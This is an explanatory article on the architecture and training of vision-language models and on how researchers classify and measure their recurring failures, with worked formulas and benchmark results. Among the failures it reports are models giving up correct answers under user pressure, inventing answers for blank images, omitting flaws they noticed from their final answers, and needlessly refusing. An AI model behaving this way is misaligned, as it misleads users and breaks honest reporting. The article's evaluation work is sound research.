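# Finding and fixing recurring failures in large vision-language models

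## How these models work and what counts as a recurring failure

A large vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to ask questions about photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and operate software from screenshots, and researchers are testing them as a source of guidance for self-driving cars and household robots. Many of their mistakes follow a pattern, in which the same kind of picture or question repeatedly leads to the same kind of wrong answer. Developers can describe such a pattern, count how often it occurs, look for its cause and train the model against it.

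### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models use a small connector to join an image encoder, already trained on pictures, to a language model previously trained only on text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout in a widely used open family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

First, the encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen3.8, a later Qwen model whose encoder the AllSpark team examined in *ResVision* (2026), a patch measures 16 by 16 pixels. A stack of attention layers then mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of grey fur can reflect the cat around it.

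The next component is the connector, which some papers call a projector, an adapter or a merger. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The connector, usually a network of only two layers, converts the encoder's vectors into the same format, so the language model can process them like token vectors. In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder E turns an image x into patch vectors V = E(x), the projector P turns those into Z = P(V), and the language model receives the sequence [Z ; emb(q)], which is the converted image followed by the embedded question q.

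Researchers call the converted vectors visual tokens. The Qwen3.8 connector merges each two-by-two block of patches, so one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a picture of 800 by 800 pixels becomes 25 × 25 = 625 tokens. A shoe 63 pixels wide in a larger photograph gets about two tokens across its width, so the language model receives all its information about the shoe's stripes through a handful of vectors. Developers also cap the total number of tokens, because each one requires computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists settings from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image.

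Last, the language model writes the answer. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. It picks one, appends it and repeats. For an image v, a question q and an answer made of tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on:

p(a | v, q) = p(a₁ | v, q) × p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) × p(a₃ | v, q, a₁, a₂) × …

The image is only one influence on each factor in the formula. Another is the language prior, the probabilities the model would assign to the next token based only on what it learned from text. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a green tomato. The encoder detects the green, but the model may answer "red" because most texts describe ripe tomatoes. That answer would be a hallucination, the usual word for output that states something the image does not show.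 Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so an early error can distort the rest of the answer.

Some models depart from this layout. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. It passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters, while the larger versions use an encoder with 550 million parameters. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes another alternative, native multimodal pre-training, in which developers train one model from scratch on interleaved images and text instead of joining two finished parts. Developers still commonly add vision to a finished language model, however, and in the controlled comparisons in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), encoder-free models did worse at answering questions about images.

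### How developers train them

Training starts with image-text pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of text. The Qwen team first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and text in images. It then unfroze everything and trained on roughly two trillion more tokens. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the usual recipe keeps this text-centred objective in the stage after pretraining, so the model is not directly rewarded for using the picture. It can predict the next word without the picture when the surrounding words provide enough information.

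A pretrained model can continue a text about a picture, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers address this with instruction tuning. They collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses by minimising the average negative log-probability of their tokens. The general name for this procedure is supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL's supervised fine-tuning used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only.

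Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good answers but doesn't indicate which of its own answers are bad. Preference training does, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, describes the two main versions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts the rankings, and a learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. The French company Mistral uses an online variant of DPO for *Ministral 3* (2026), in which the model being trained produces two new answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Mistral found this particularly important for reducing answers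 that never end.

In reinforcement learning more broadly, the model attempts a task many times and a reward scores each attempt. A program can do the scoring when the answer is checkable. For the image tasks of *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA used four such checkers, which match strings, compare mathematical expressions, look up the letter of a multiple-choice answer or measure how far a click landed from its target. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts within a group. As *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) gives it, attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

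Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a counting question eight times and gets it right twice, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and provide no training signal. NVIDIA therefore dropped image prompts that the model already passed at least 80% of the time, and the Qwen team dropped multimodal prompts on which all 16 attempts failed. As a repair method, this kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen something the model does occasionally, but it gets little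 training signal on tasks where the model never succeeds.

Developers arrange the later training stages differently. NVIDIA runs preference training and then several rounds of reinforcement learning. The Qwen team includes human preferences in a general reinforcement learning stage, and Mistral ends the training of its instruction-following models with preference training.

### One wrong answer and a failure mode

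A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a recurring failure. If a model misreads the time on a clock in a photograph, the cause may be glare on the glass or an unusual dial. It may also be chance, since models usually pick tokens partly at random and can answer the same prompt correctly on the next try. For that reason, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of questions that people find easy, runs every prompt six times.

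In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the FlagEval team at BAAI, a Chinese research institute, tested 18 models on reading clocks and other measuring instruments. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, answered "10:10" for 73% of the photographed clocks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for 20%, although the team had deliberately excluded clocks showing 10:10 from the photographs. The team suspects the training data is the cause, since advertisements and product listings often set the hands to 10:10 because it looks good. This pattern is more useful than a single wrong answer because it describes when the error will occur.

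Engineers have older words for this. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which a failure is a system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits and a failure mode is the way a failure manifests itself, while warning that usage differs between standards. For vision-language models, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, offer a definition that one can compute with, and they build an automatic search on it. Let C be a condition that an input can satisfy, for instance "the picture shows a clock whose hands are not at 10:10". The failure rate of C is

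f(C) = the probability of a wrong answer over random inputs that satisfy C

and C is a failure mode if f(C) ≥ t for some chosen threshold t.

Nobody can test a model on every picture of a clock, so we estimate its failure rate f by testing it on a sample of m pictures and dividing the number of wrong answers by m. The standard error of this estimate is √(f(1 − f)/m). If f is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11 with 20 pictures and about 0.035 with 200.

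Practically every "10:10" answer on the FlagEval photographs was wrong, so these answers alone put f(C) for Qwen2.5-VL-72B at at least about 0.73. At t = 0.5, that is a failure mode. For GPT-5, such answers contribute only 0.20. But f(C) counts every wrong answer, and GPT-5 correctly read only 18% of the photographed dials, including clocks, so its failure rate for the broader condition "the picture shows a dial" is about 0.82. Both models date from 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a separate clock test, compared with 90.1% for people.

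The formula leaves several choices open that can change whether a condition counts as a recurring failure. One is where the random inputs come from. If someone tested a model on clocks using pictures from a watchmaker's catalogue, where most watches are set to 10:10, a model that always answered 10:10 would look excellent. The threshold should also be well above the model's ordinary error rate, or nearly every condition will qualify, and the makers of a braking system will want a lower threshold than the makers of a photo album. Someone also has to choose whether a person or a second model judges which answers are wrong. Finally, a failure rate of 0.5 can be the average of a narrower condition under which the model always fails and another under which it never does.

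*ProbeLLM* (2026) instead defines a failure mode as a structured subset of the failing inputs, on which the model fails consistently. The method groups similar failures and has a language model describe each group. This suits open-ended questions, where nobody can list the conditions in advance. Its weakness is that a group of similar failures doesn't give a failure rate. A hundred miscounted crowds are hard to interpret without knowing how many crowds the model counted correctly. *ProbeLLM* partly addresses this by pairing failures at the edge of a group with the nearest inputs that the model got right. The rate f(C) already accounts for correct answers, so it is the better working definition whenever C can be stated.

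### Failures of ability and failures of conduct

Some failures happen because the model cannot do what the question requires, such as counting a crowd or reading a gauge. Others happen even though the model could give a good answer. It may repeat a phrase until it hits the length limit, drop a correct answer because the user objected (which researchers call sycophancy), or refuse a harmless request. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls what a system can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity.

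The two behave differently under repair, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the reason in mathematical form. For an ability, more is always better:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For a tendency, too little and too much both do harm, so they multiply two such curves:

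P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u (A scales the peak to 1). For example, if θ is a model's readiness to refuse, the model helps with dangerous requests below l and turns away harmless ones above u. A correction to refusals can therefore overshoot, whereas greater counting ability never makes counting worse. Chaudhary and colleagues saw both kinds of error in indoor robotics, where models missed some hazards and raised false alarms elsewhere.

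A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model is sycophantic or lacks knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a study of text models, asks each question first without pressure and then with it. A model is being sycophantic if it answers correctly at first and then changes its answer under pressure. If its first answer was already wrong and it then changes it, the model lacked the knowledge, and training it to resist pressure would only make it keep its errors. The same test works when the question includes an image.

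Sometimes a model's internal activations contain evidence of an ability that its answers don't show. *To See or To Please* (2026) compares a model's behaviour on real and blank images. In 28.1% of the image-question pairs, the model gave a made-up answer without any pressure from a user, even though a simple classifier could use its internal activations to tell blank images from real ones almost perfectly.

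The 10:10 answers seem to mix both kinds, since training largely removed the habit but left most of the inability to read a pointer. When the FlagEval team trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic instruments, with clock times spread evenly, "10:10" fell from 24% to 3% of its answers on photographed clocks, but its accuracy across all the photographed instruments rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%.

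The Qwen team treats two kinds of failure separately in its last training stage. It targets false expectations with tasks that have checkable answers, such as counter-intuitive counting and reading difficult clocks. Repetition and unwanted language switching are too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct efficiently, so the team collects prompts known to trigger them and penalises these behaviours on those prompts.

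People who work on these failures usually start by naming the kinds and measuring how often each occurs, then look for failures nobody has listed yet. Once they have some idea of the cause, they can change the training data, train the model further, or catch its errors while it runs. They then have to test whether the fix works on cases it was not made for.

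## Naming the kinds of failure

To count a failure mode, researchers need a name for it and a rule for deciding which wrong answers it covers. They call a set of such names a taxonomy. Most taxonomies for vision-language models cover similar failures but divide them differently, so a single wrong answer can have several correct labels.

### Objects, numbers and positions

The best-known kind is a hallucination about an object, an attribute or a relation. In an example from Shu and colleagues, a model shown a green apple on a table can miss the apple, call it red, or describe it as floating in the air. Relations include actions, as when a model says that a cat sitting on a book is reading it. Formally, if O is the set of objects in the picture and O′ the set in the answer, the model has hallucinated an object when O′ contains something that O does not. This definition excludes the missed apple,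 because omitting an object adds nothing to O′. Counting omissions therefore requires a separate label.

Miscounting and errors of position or direction occur even in models that rarely miss an object. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 300 two-choice questions about pairs of pictures. People easily see the difference between the two pictures in a pair, but a common image encoder represents them almost identically. The team sorted the questions into nine categories and counted a category as a failure mode for a model if it got fewer than 80% of the questions right, or fewer than 70% of the pairs.

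By the 80% rule, nine of the 11 models failed on counting and nine on position. Seven failed on viewpoint and six on orientation. All 11 passed on whether a specific feature was present, and only Grok 4 failed on colour. Three image generators, working from prompts that matched the questions, also failed on counting.

Counting looks like a shared weakness, since the models averaged 75% on it and 90% on the presence of features, but the test is too small to settle which models have that weakness. The percentages imply that there are only 24 counting questions. Four of the nine failing models got 19 of them right, or 79%, and one more correct answer would have put each of the four above the threshold.

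Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared models of different sizes within four open families. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 84% of a set of jigsaw questions, while the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62%. They also note that the Qwen team's own results on a counting test fell from 88.4% to 80.5% between the 2-billion and 8-billion models. On 13 types of question, a larger model did clearly worse than a smaller one in at least three of the four families. Such reversals made up only 375 of 10,434 comparisons, and overall scores mostly rose with size, so a label as broad as "image understanding" would have hidden them.

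### Misread text and familiar answers

When a model gets a question wrong because the text is in a picture, it has often read the text correctly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same questions as ordinary text and as images of text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems as text and 31% as images. When it had to transcribe the image first and then answer from its own transcription, it solved 95%, so it could evidently read the problems.

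Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gap between text and image input to skipped intermediate steps. Most of the models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when given images. The font changed accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and handwriting was the worst. Yet two models that the team tested on transcription got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong. The gap also depends on the model and the material. GPT-5.2 did as well on the mathematics images as on the text, and all five models tested on pages from real scientific papers did better with images.

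Another kind of error occurs when someone alters a familiar picture or question and the model answers as if it were unchanged. The standard demonstration, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), used images of birds with three legs and mammals with five. Five leading models of early 2025 counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the usual number for the animal. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that asking about a specific area of the image can remove this kind of error in open models. In those cases the model had the visual information but did not use it to answer the original question.

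### Flawed questions

Sometimes the question itself is flawed. A user may ask about a diagram they forgot to attach, or describe a chart incorrectly. Li, Li and colleagues (*MMPCBench*, 2026) tested 14 models released in 2025 on 3,146 questions that have no valid answer as written. They had three AI models insert flaws into existing exam-style questions, producing about 12,000 candidates. Other models and then human annotators removed candidates that lacked the intended flaw or still had an answer.

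A response counts as a detection only if it explicitly points out the problem. A model that silently corrects the question gets no credit. By this strict standard the models detected 33.2% of the flaws on average, with large differences between the 12 subtypes:

| Type | What is wrong | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| Expression error | Ambiguous wording | 15.7% |
| Expression error | Unclear task | 23.1% |
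| Premise contradiction | Text conflicts with image | 30.7% |
| Premise contradiction | Two images conflict | 12.4% |
| Premise contradiction | Text conflicts with itself | 39.0% |
| Missing premise | Picture lightly damaged | 18.9% |
| Missing premise | Picture moderately damaged | 19.1% |
| Missing premise | Picture severely damaged | 18.9% |
| Missing premise | No image | 46.0% |
| Missing premise | No instruction | 27.2% |
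| Missing premise | Image unrelated to the question | 56.9% |
| Beyond capability | No evidence could settle the answer | 71.4% |

Models were much better at noticing that a question was unanswerable in principle than that two images conflicted. The amount of visual damage made almost no difference on average, even though severe damage affected 70–80% of the important regions and light damage 20–30%.

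Li and colleagues also graded each detected flaw from 0 to 2 for the diagnosis (D) and for the usefulness of the response (S), such as a correction or a request for clarification. Their overall score is

quality = detection rate × (D/2 + S/2) / 2

GPT-5.1 detected only 31.7% of the flaws but handled those very well, with D = 1.79 and S = 1.95. Its overall score was 29.6 out of 100. Qwen3-VL-235B had lower grades (D = 1.47, S = 1.69) but detected 60.0% of the flaws and scored 47.4. Across the 14 models, the detection rate accounts for nearly all the difference in overall scores.

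A low detection rate can mean that a model fails to detect flaws or that it detects them but leaves them out of its answer. In five models whose reasoning was available to read, an average of 47% of the flaws appeared in the reasoning but only 28% in the final answers. Depending on the model, 28% to 68% of the flaws that appeared in the reasoning were missing from the answer. The two failures deserve separate labels because failing to detect a missing diagram shows a lack of ability, while detecting it and answering anyway is a problem of conduct.

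### Wrong claims from the user

A model may also read a picture correctly and then abandon its answer when the user contradicts it. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured this in five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly, then asked them again with a wrong answer from the user. They expressed the wrong answer in five ways: as a plain statement, a belief, a strong conviction, the view of an authority, or the view of other people.

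The plain statement was the most effective form, with models adopting the user's answer in 57.9% of these cases on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority. It still ranked first when the prompts were reworded, though the order of the weaker forms was less stable. Models also differed widely. Across the five forms, Gemini 3 Flash adopted the user's answer in an average of 17% of cases and Mistral Small 4 in 60%.

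The subject of the picture mattered too. Islam and colleagues had a panel of models judge whether a model deferred to the user's claim in its reasoning instead of checking it against the image. The panel found this in 63.6% of cases for yes/no questions about pathology images and 15.9% for questions about social stereotypes. When the wrong claim came in a second message, after the model had answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on pathology rose from 76.4% to 95.7%. A yes/no format may inflate such rates, because any change of answer agrees with the user.

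Moral judgements show a similar pattern. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026) tested how models responded when a user disputed their judgement of an image without offering new evidence. Average sycophancy was 33.5–42.9% in open models and 7.3–16.4% in proprietary ones, and models switched from right to wrong substantially more often than the reverse.

### False alarms, repetition and harmful requests

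A model that objects to more flawed questions may also object to more questions that are valid. Li and colleagues checked this for seven models, using 639 valid questions and a flawed version of each. Qwen3-VL-235B detected 58.8% of the flaws but also objected to 18.8% of the valid questions. Gemini 3 Pro detected 38.3% of the flaws and objected to 1.25% of the valid questions.

Which is better depends on how often users ask flawed questions. If one question in 20 is flawed, these rates imply that only about 14% of Qwen3-VL-235B's objections would be justified, compared with about 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's. No model outright refused more than one of the 639 valid questions. But these were academic questions, and needless refusal is a bigger concern when a harmless request resembles a dangerous one, such as a question about the kitchen knife in a photograph.

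Endless repetition, such as the same list entry over and over, is easy to recognise. It needs its own label because the text before the loop may be correct. The Qwen team found that it is rare, so a random sample of failures may contain no examples. Prompts known to trigger it give a better test.

Compliance with harmful requests is the opposite error to needless refusal. The harm may be in the text, in the image or only in the combination, so a labeller has to see both. Developers should count the two errors separately but report them together, so that readers can see when fixing one has made the other more common.

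### Symptom, skill and cause

Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs and a model answers that it has four. This is an attribute error if failures are sorted by symptom, meaning what is wrong with the answer, because the model found the dog but gave it a wrong property. It is a counting error if they are sorted by the skill the question requires. It is probably a case of the language prior overriding the image if they are sorted by cause.

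The symptom label is the easiest to assign because a judge needs only the picture and the answer. That makes it suitable for tracking how often a failure occurs and whether a fix reduces it, but the label gives little guidance on what the fix should be.

A skill label such as "counting" helps a developer decide which test questions to write or which training examples to collect. But it can also lead the developer to choose the wrong examples. For instance, more training on counting the legs of ordinary dogs would reward the answer "four" whether or not the model used the picture.

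The cause label is the most useful for choosing a repair, but it usually requires an experiment. The encoder might have lost the fifth leg, for example, in which case the language prior only filled a gap. *To See or To Please* offers one such experiment, which replaces the image with a black one and applies three tests in order:

- **Does the model register the change?** The first score is the largest increase in the average log-probability per token of sentences such as "The image is completely black". If it is 1.5 or less, the label is perceptual blindness.
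- **Does the image affect the answer?** The second score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the real image and with the black one. This measures how far two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. At 1.0 or less, the label is language shortcut.
- **What does the model do with the black image?** If it gives an answer anyway, the label is visual sycophancy. If it refuses or says that the image is black, the label is robust refusal, which is the desired behaviour.

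Of 9,000 combinations of model, image and question, 5.6% showed perceptual blindness, 18.6% language shortcut, 28.1% visual sycophancy and 47.8% robust refusal. Pixtral-12B showed visual sycophancy in 72% of its cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98% of theirs. These shares depend partly on the choice of thresholds. Raising the second threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share of visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%.

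"Sycophancy" has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Islam and colleagues, because no user is applying pressure. The four labels describe how a model treats an image, and they barely predict whether it answers the original question correctly. Reading a model's answers is a poor way to find the causes of its failures, because in 20 of 25 cases of visual sycophancy, two human annotators saw no sign in the response that the image had been black.

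Longer answers let annotators label individual passages. *DyCo-RL* (2026) had annotators mark which passages in 200 failed attempts at visual mathematics problems expressed visual grounding or textual reasoning, and whether each was correct. But the error does not always come from the written reasoning. Islam and colleagues replaced the reasoning a model wrote under pressure from a user's wrong claim with the correct reasoning it had produced earlier, and left the claim in place. This restored 79.2% of the lost answers on mathematical figures but only 31.4% on pathology images.

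### The edge-device study

Phones, cameras and other edge devices have little memory, so developers often run small or compressed models on them. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) investigated whether such models fail differently or only more often. It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model at 16 bits. Both models answered 2,000 questions about photographs and wrote captions for 2,000 more photographs.

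Erol's taxonomy has three main categories:

- **Object blindness:** the model fails to identify a prominent object.
- **Semantic drift:** the model identifies the right kind of object but gets its colour, number, action or position wrong.
- **Prior bias:** the model gives an answer that is plausible for such a scene but does not depend on the actual image.

Two further categories cover spatial or relational errors and everything else. When several of the main categories fit, the label goes to the most proximal cause, which Erol defines as the failure that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. GPT-4o then labelled 100 failures for each model on each task, with these results:

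| Label | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen2.5-VL, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen2.5-VL, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial or relational | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

Semantic drift was the most common label for both models on both tasks. The smaller model missed objects in captions more often. The larger one showed more prior bias on questions, although 11 cases against 3 is weak evidence.

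These results don't isolate the effect of compression, because the models differ in size, numerical precision and design, and the more heavily compressed one is also the larger. Erol ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16 bits only in a separate test with blurred pictures. The test used 100 pictures that both original models had handled correctly, and each got three wrong after the pictures were blurred. The 16-bit Qwen model got 97 right with or without blur. This hints that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur, but the samples are small. Erol measured only accuracy on the blurred pictures and didn't categorize the new errors, so the study provides no evidence on whether image corruption changes the mix of failures.

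The labels are also uncertain because GPT-4o assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's response, without the picture, so it could not check whether an object was visible. The categories also overlap, since a wrong count fits both semantic drift and the spatial category. Object blindness and semantic drift describe symptoms, while prior bias describes a cause, so the answer "four" for the five-legged dog fits semantic drift and prior bias equally well. Erol's tie-break is sensible in principle, but applying it here requires knowing whether the model would answer correctly without the prior's influence, which nobody can determine from the text alone.

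None of the failure categories covered one of the largest differences between the two models. Erol took objects that the models had correctly identified and asked whether it was true that the objects were not shown. SmolVLM2 wrongly said yes in 98% of these trials on the question set and in all of them on the caption set. Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in 49% of trials on the question set and 86% on the caption set. SmolVLM2 might have trouble with negation or with following a complicated instruction, and the test can't distinguish the two.

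### Rules for a label set

Each set of labels should sort failures on one basis, such as symptom or cause. A team that wants both can record them in separate columns. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of questions in Korean, separately records one root cause, one to three failure categories, and a severity rating for each error. Each skill label should name a single skill. "Counting" is better than "counting and spatial reasoning", because a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

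Some answers will still fit two labels, so the team needs a written tie-break rule. For symptoms, a simple rule is to label the first error in the answer, since later ones may follow from it. For causes, Erol's rule works if someone can run the necessary test. The team should also try its rule on cases where the right label is obvious. Earlier versions of *To See or To Please* counted a response to a black image as visual sycophancy if the model assigned it a higher probability than a standard refusal sentence. A model nearly always assigns its own response the higher probability, even when that response is a refusal, so the rule mislabeled 4,299 refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B invented answers for only 1.1% of the black images, yet the rule labeled 98.9% of its cases visual sycophancy.

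An "other" class keeps labellers from forcing unfamiliar errors into the nearest category. When the class is large, as it was for Qwen2.5-VL on Erol's questions (22 of 100 failures), someone should read those cases and look for a missing label.

Finally, two people who can see the pictures should label the same sample independently and compare their labels before discussing them. Checking existing labels is a weaker test, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label tends to accept it. *AgentVQA* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the best-fitting label for each of its own errors and then reviewed 100 labels by hand. Such a review can catch obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show whether someone who hadn't seen the labels would have chosen the same ones.

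The simplest agreement figure is the share of cases in which both labellers chose the same label. This can look impressive when one label is very common, because two people who used it most of the time would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

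Say two people label 100 wrong answers as either attribute or object errors. They agree on 85 attribute errors and 5 object errors. In the other 10 cases they disagree, five in each direction. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each person used "attribute" 90 times and "object" 10 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If they had instead agreed on 45 errors of each kind, with the same 10 disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The same effect appears in *To See or To Please*'s human study. The two annotators agreed on 90.0% of cases for one question, with a kappa of 0.84, and on 91.3% for another, with a kappa of only 0.75.

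By a common convention, which Li and colleagues follow, kappa values above about 0.6 indicate substantial agreement. Their annotators reached 0.85 when screening the flawed questions. The annotators for *DyCo-RL* also reached 0.85 before settling their disagreements. A team should calculate kappa for each column of labels, because agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Islam and colleagues' annotators agreed well on whether a model had given in to the user but less well on where in its reasoning this began, so the researchers treat their findings on the second point as exploratory.

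## Measuring how often a model fails

Once a failure has a label, a developer can estimate its failure rate from a sample of inputs. The estimate depends on which questions go into the sample, how many times the model answers each one, and how often the answer key or the judge is wrong. CHAIR and POPE, two older measures still in common use, check only whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

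### Absent objects

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The model describes a picture, and a program picks out the objects in the description and compares them with a list of what the picture contains. There are two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

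Suppose a model writes captions for two images. The first caption mentions a dog, a ball and a frisbee, but there is no frisbee in the image. The second mentions a cat and a sofa, and both are in the image. One of the five objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%.

The list of objects comes from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. The 2018 paper adds the objects named in human-written captions of the same photographs, because each source misses some objects and using only one overstates how often models fail.

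Longer captions raise CHAIRₛ even if the model's error rate per object stays the same. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being absent, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with ten objects has a 40% chance. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared the prompts "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The second prompt made captions from LLaVA, an early open model, about 40% longer and raised its CHAIRₛ from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model can also improve both CHAIR scores by mentioning fewer objects, since neither score counts omissions. Comparisons therefore need a fixed prompt and length limit. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens.

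To avoid these problems, Li, Du and colleagues replaced captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They called the test POPE, for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. The usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It comes in three variants, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

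- **Random:** any objects that are not in the picture.
- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse.

A "yes" about an absent object is a false positive (FP), which here means a hallucination. A "yes" about a present object is a true positive (TP), and a "no" about one is a false negative (FN). The main score is F1:

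precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can be misleadingly high for a model that says "yes" regardless of the question. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. LLaVA said "yes" to 95% of the questions in POPE's random setting and had an F1 of 69%. For this reason, POPE results usually include the share of "yes" answers.

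The choice of absent objects greatly affects the measured hallucination rate. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports that the open model InternVL2.5-26B hallucinated on 4% of the questions about absent objects in the random variant, 15% in the popular one and 24% in the adversarial one. All three variants used the same 500 photographs.

Neuhaus and Hein also checked the labels. Two people relabelled all the photographs by consensus and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because annotators had overlooked something small or partly hidden.

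The corrected test, RePOPE, fixes the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. On the random variant, the number of false positives almost doubled for most of the 17 models, because models had received credit for agreeing with wrong "yes" labels. InternVL2.5-26B's count rose from 60 to 111. That model fell from first to tenth in F1 averaged over the three variants, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

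Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent failures. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers early when one view of the picture seems sufficient. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of these early answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of these are correct, 41 are excluded as ambiguous, and only 56 remain errors.

Researchers still use POPE despite this. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it along with 9,000 similar questions about images from Pascal VOC, another photograph collection. The new set has three questions about absent objects for every one about a present object, so a model that always said "no" would get 75% right.

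### Asking the same question several times

Kelly and colleagues at Google, who published Humanity's First Exam in November 2026, use two scores to summarise a model's six answers to each prompt. If a model answers a prompt n times and gets c answers right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers, drawn at random from the n, is right. Pass^k is the chance that all k are right. When k is 1, both equal c/n.

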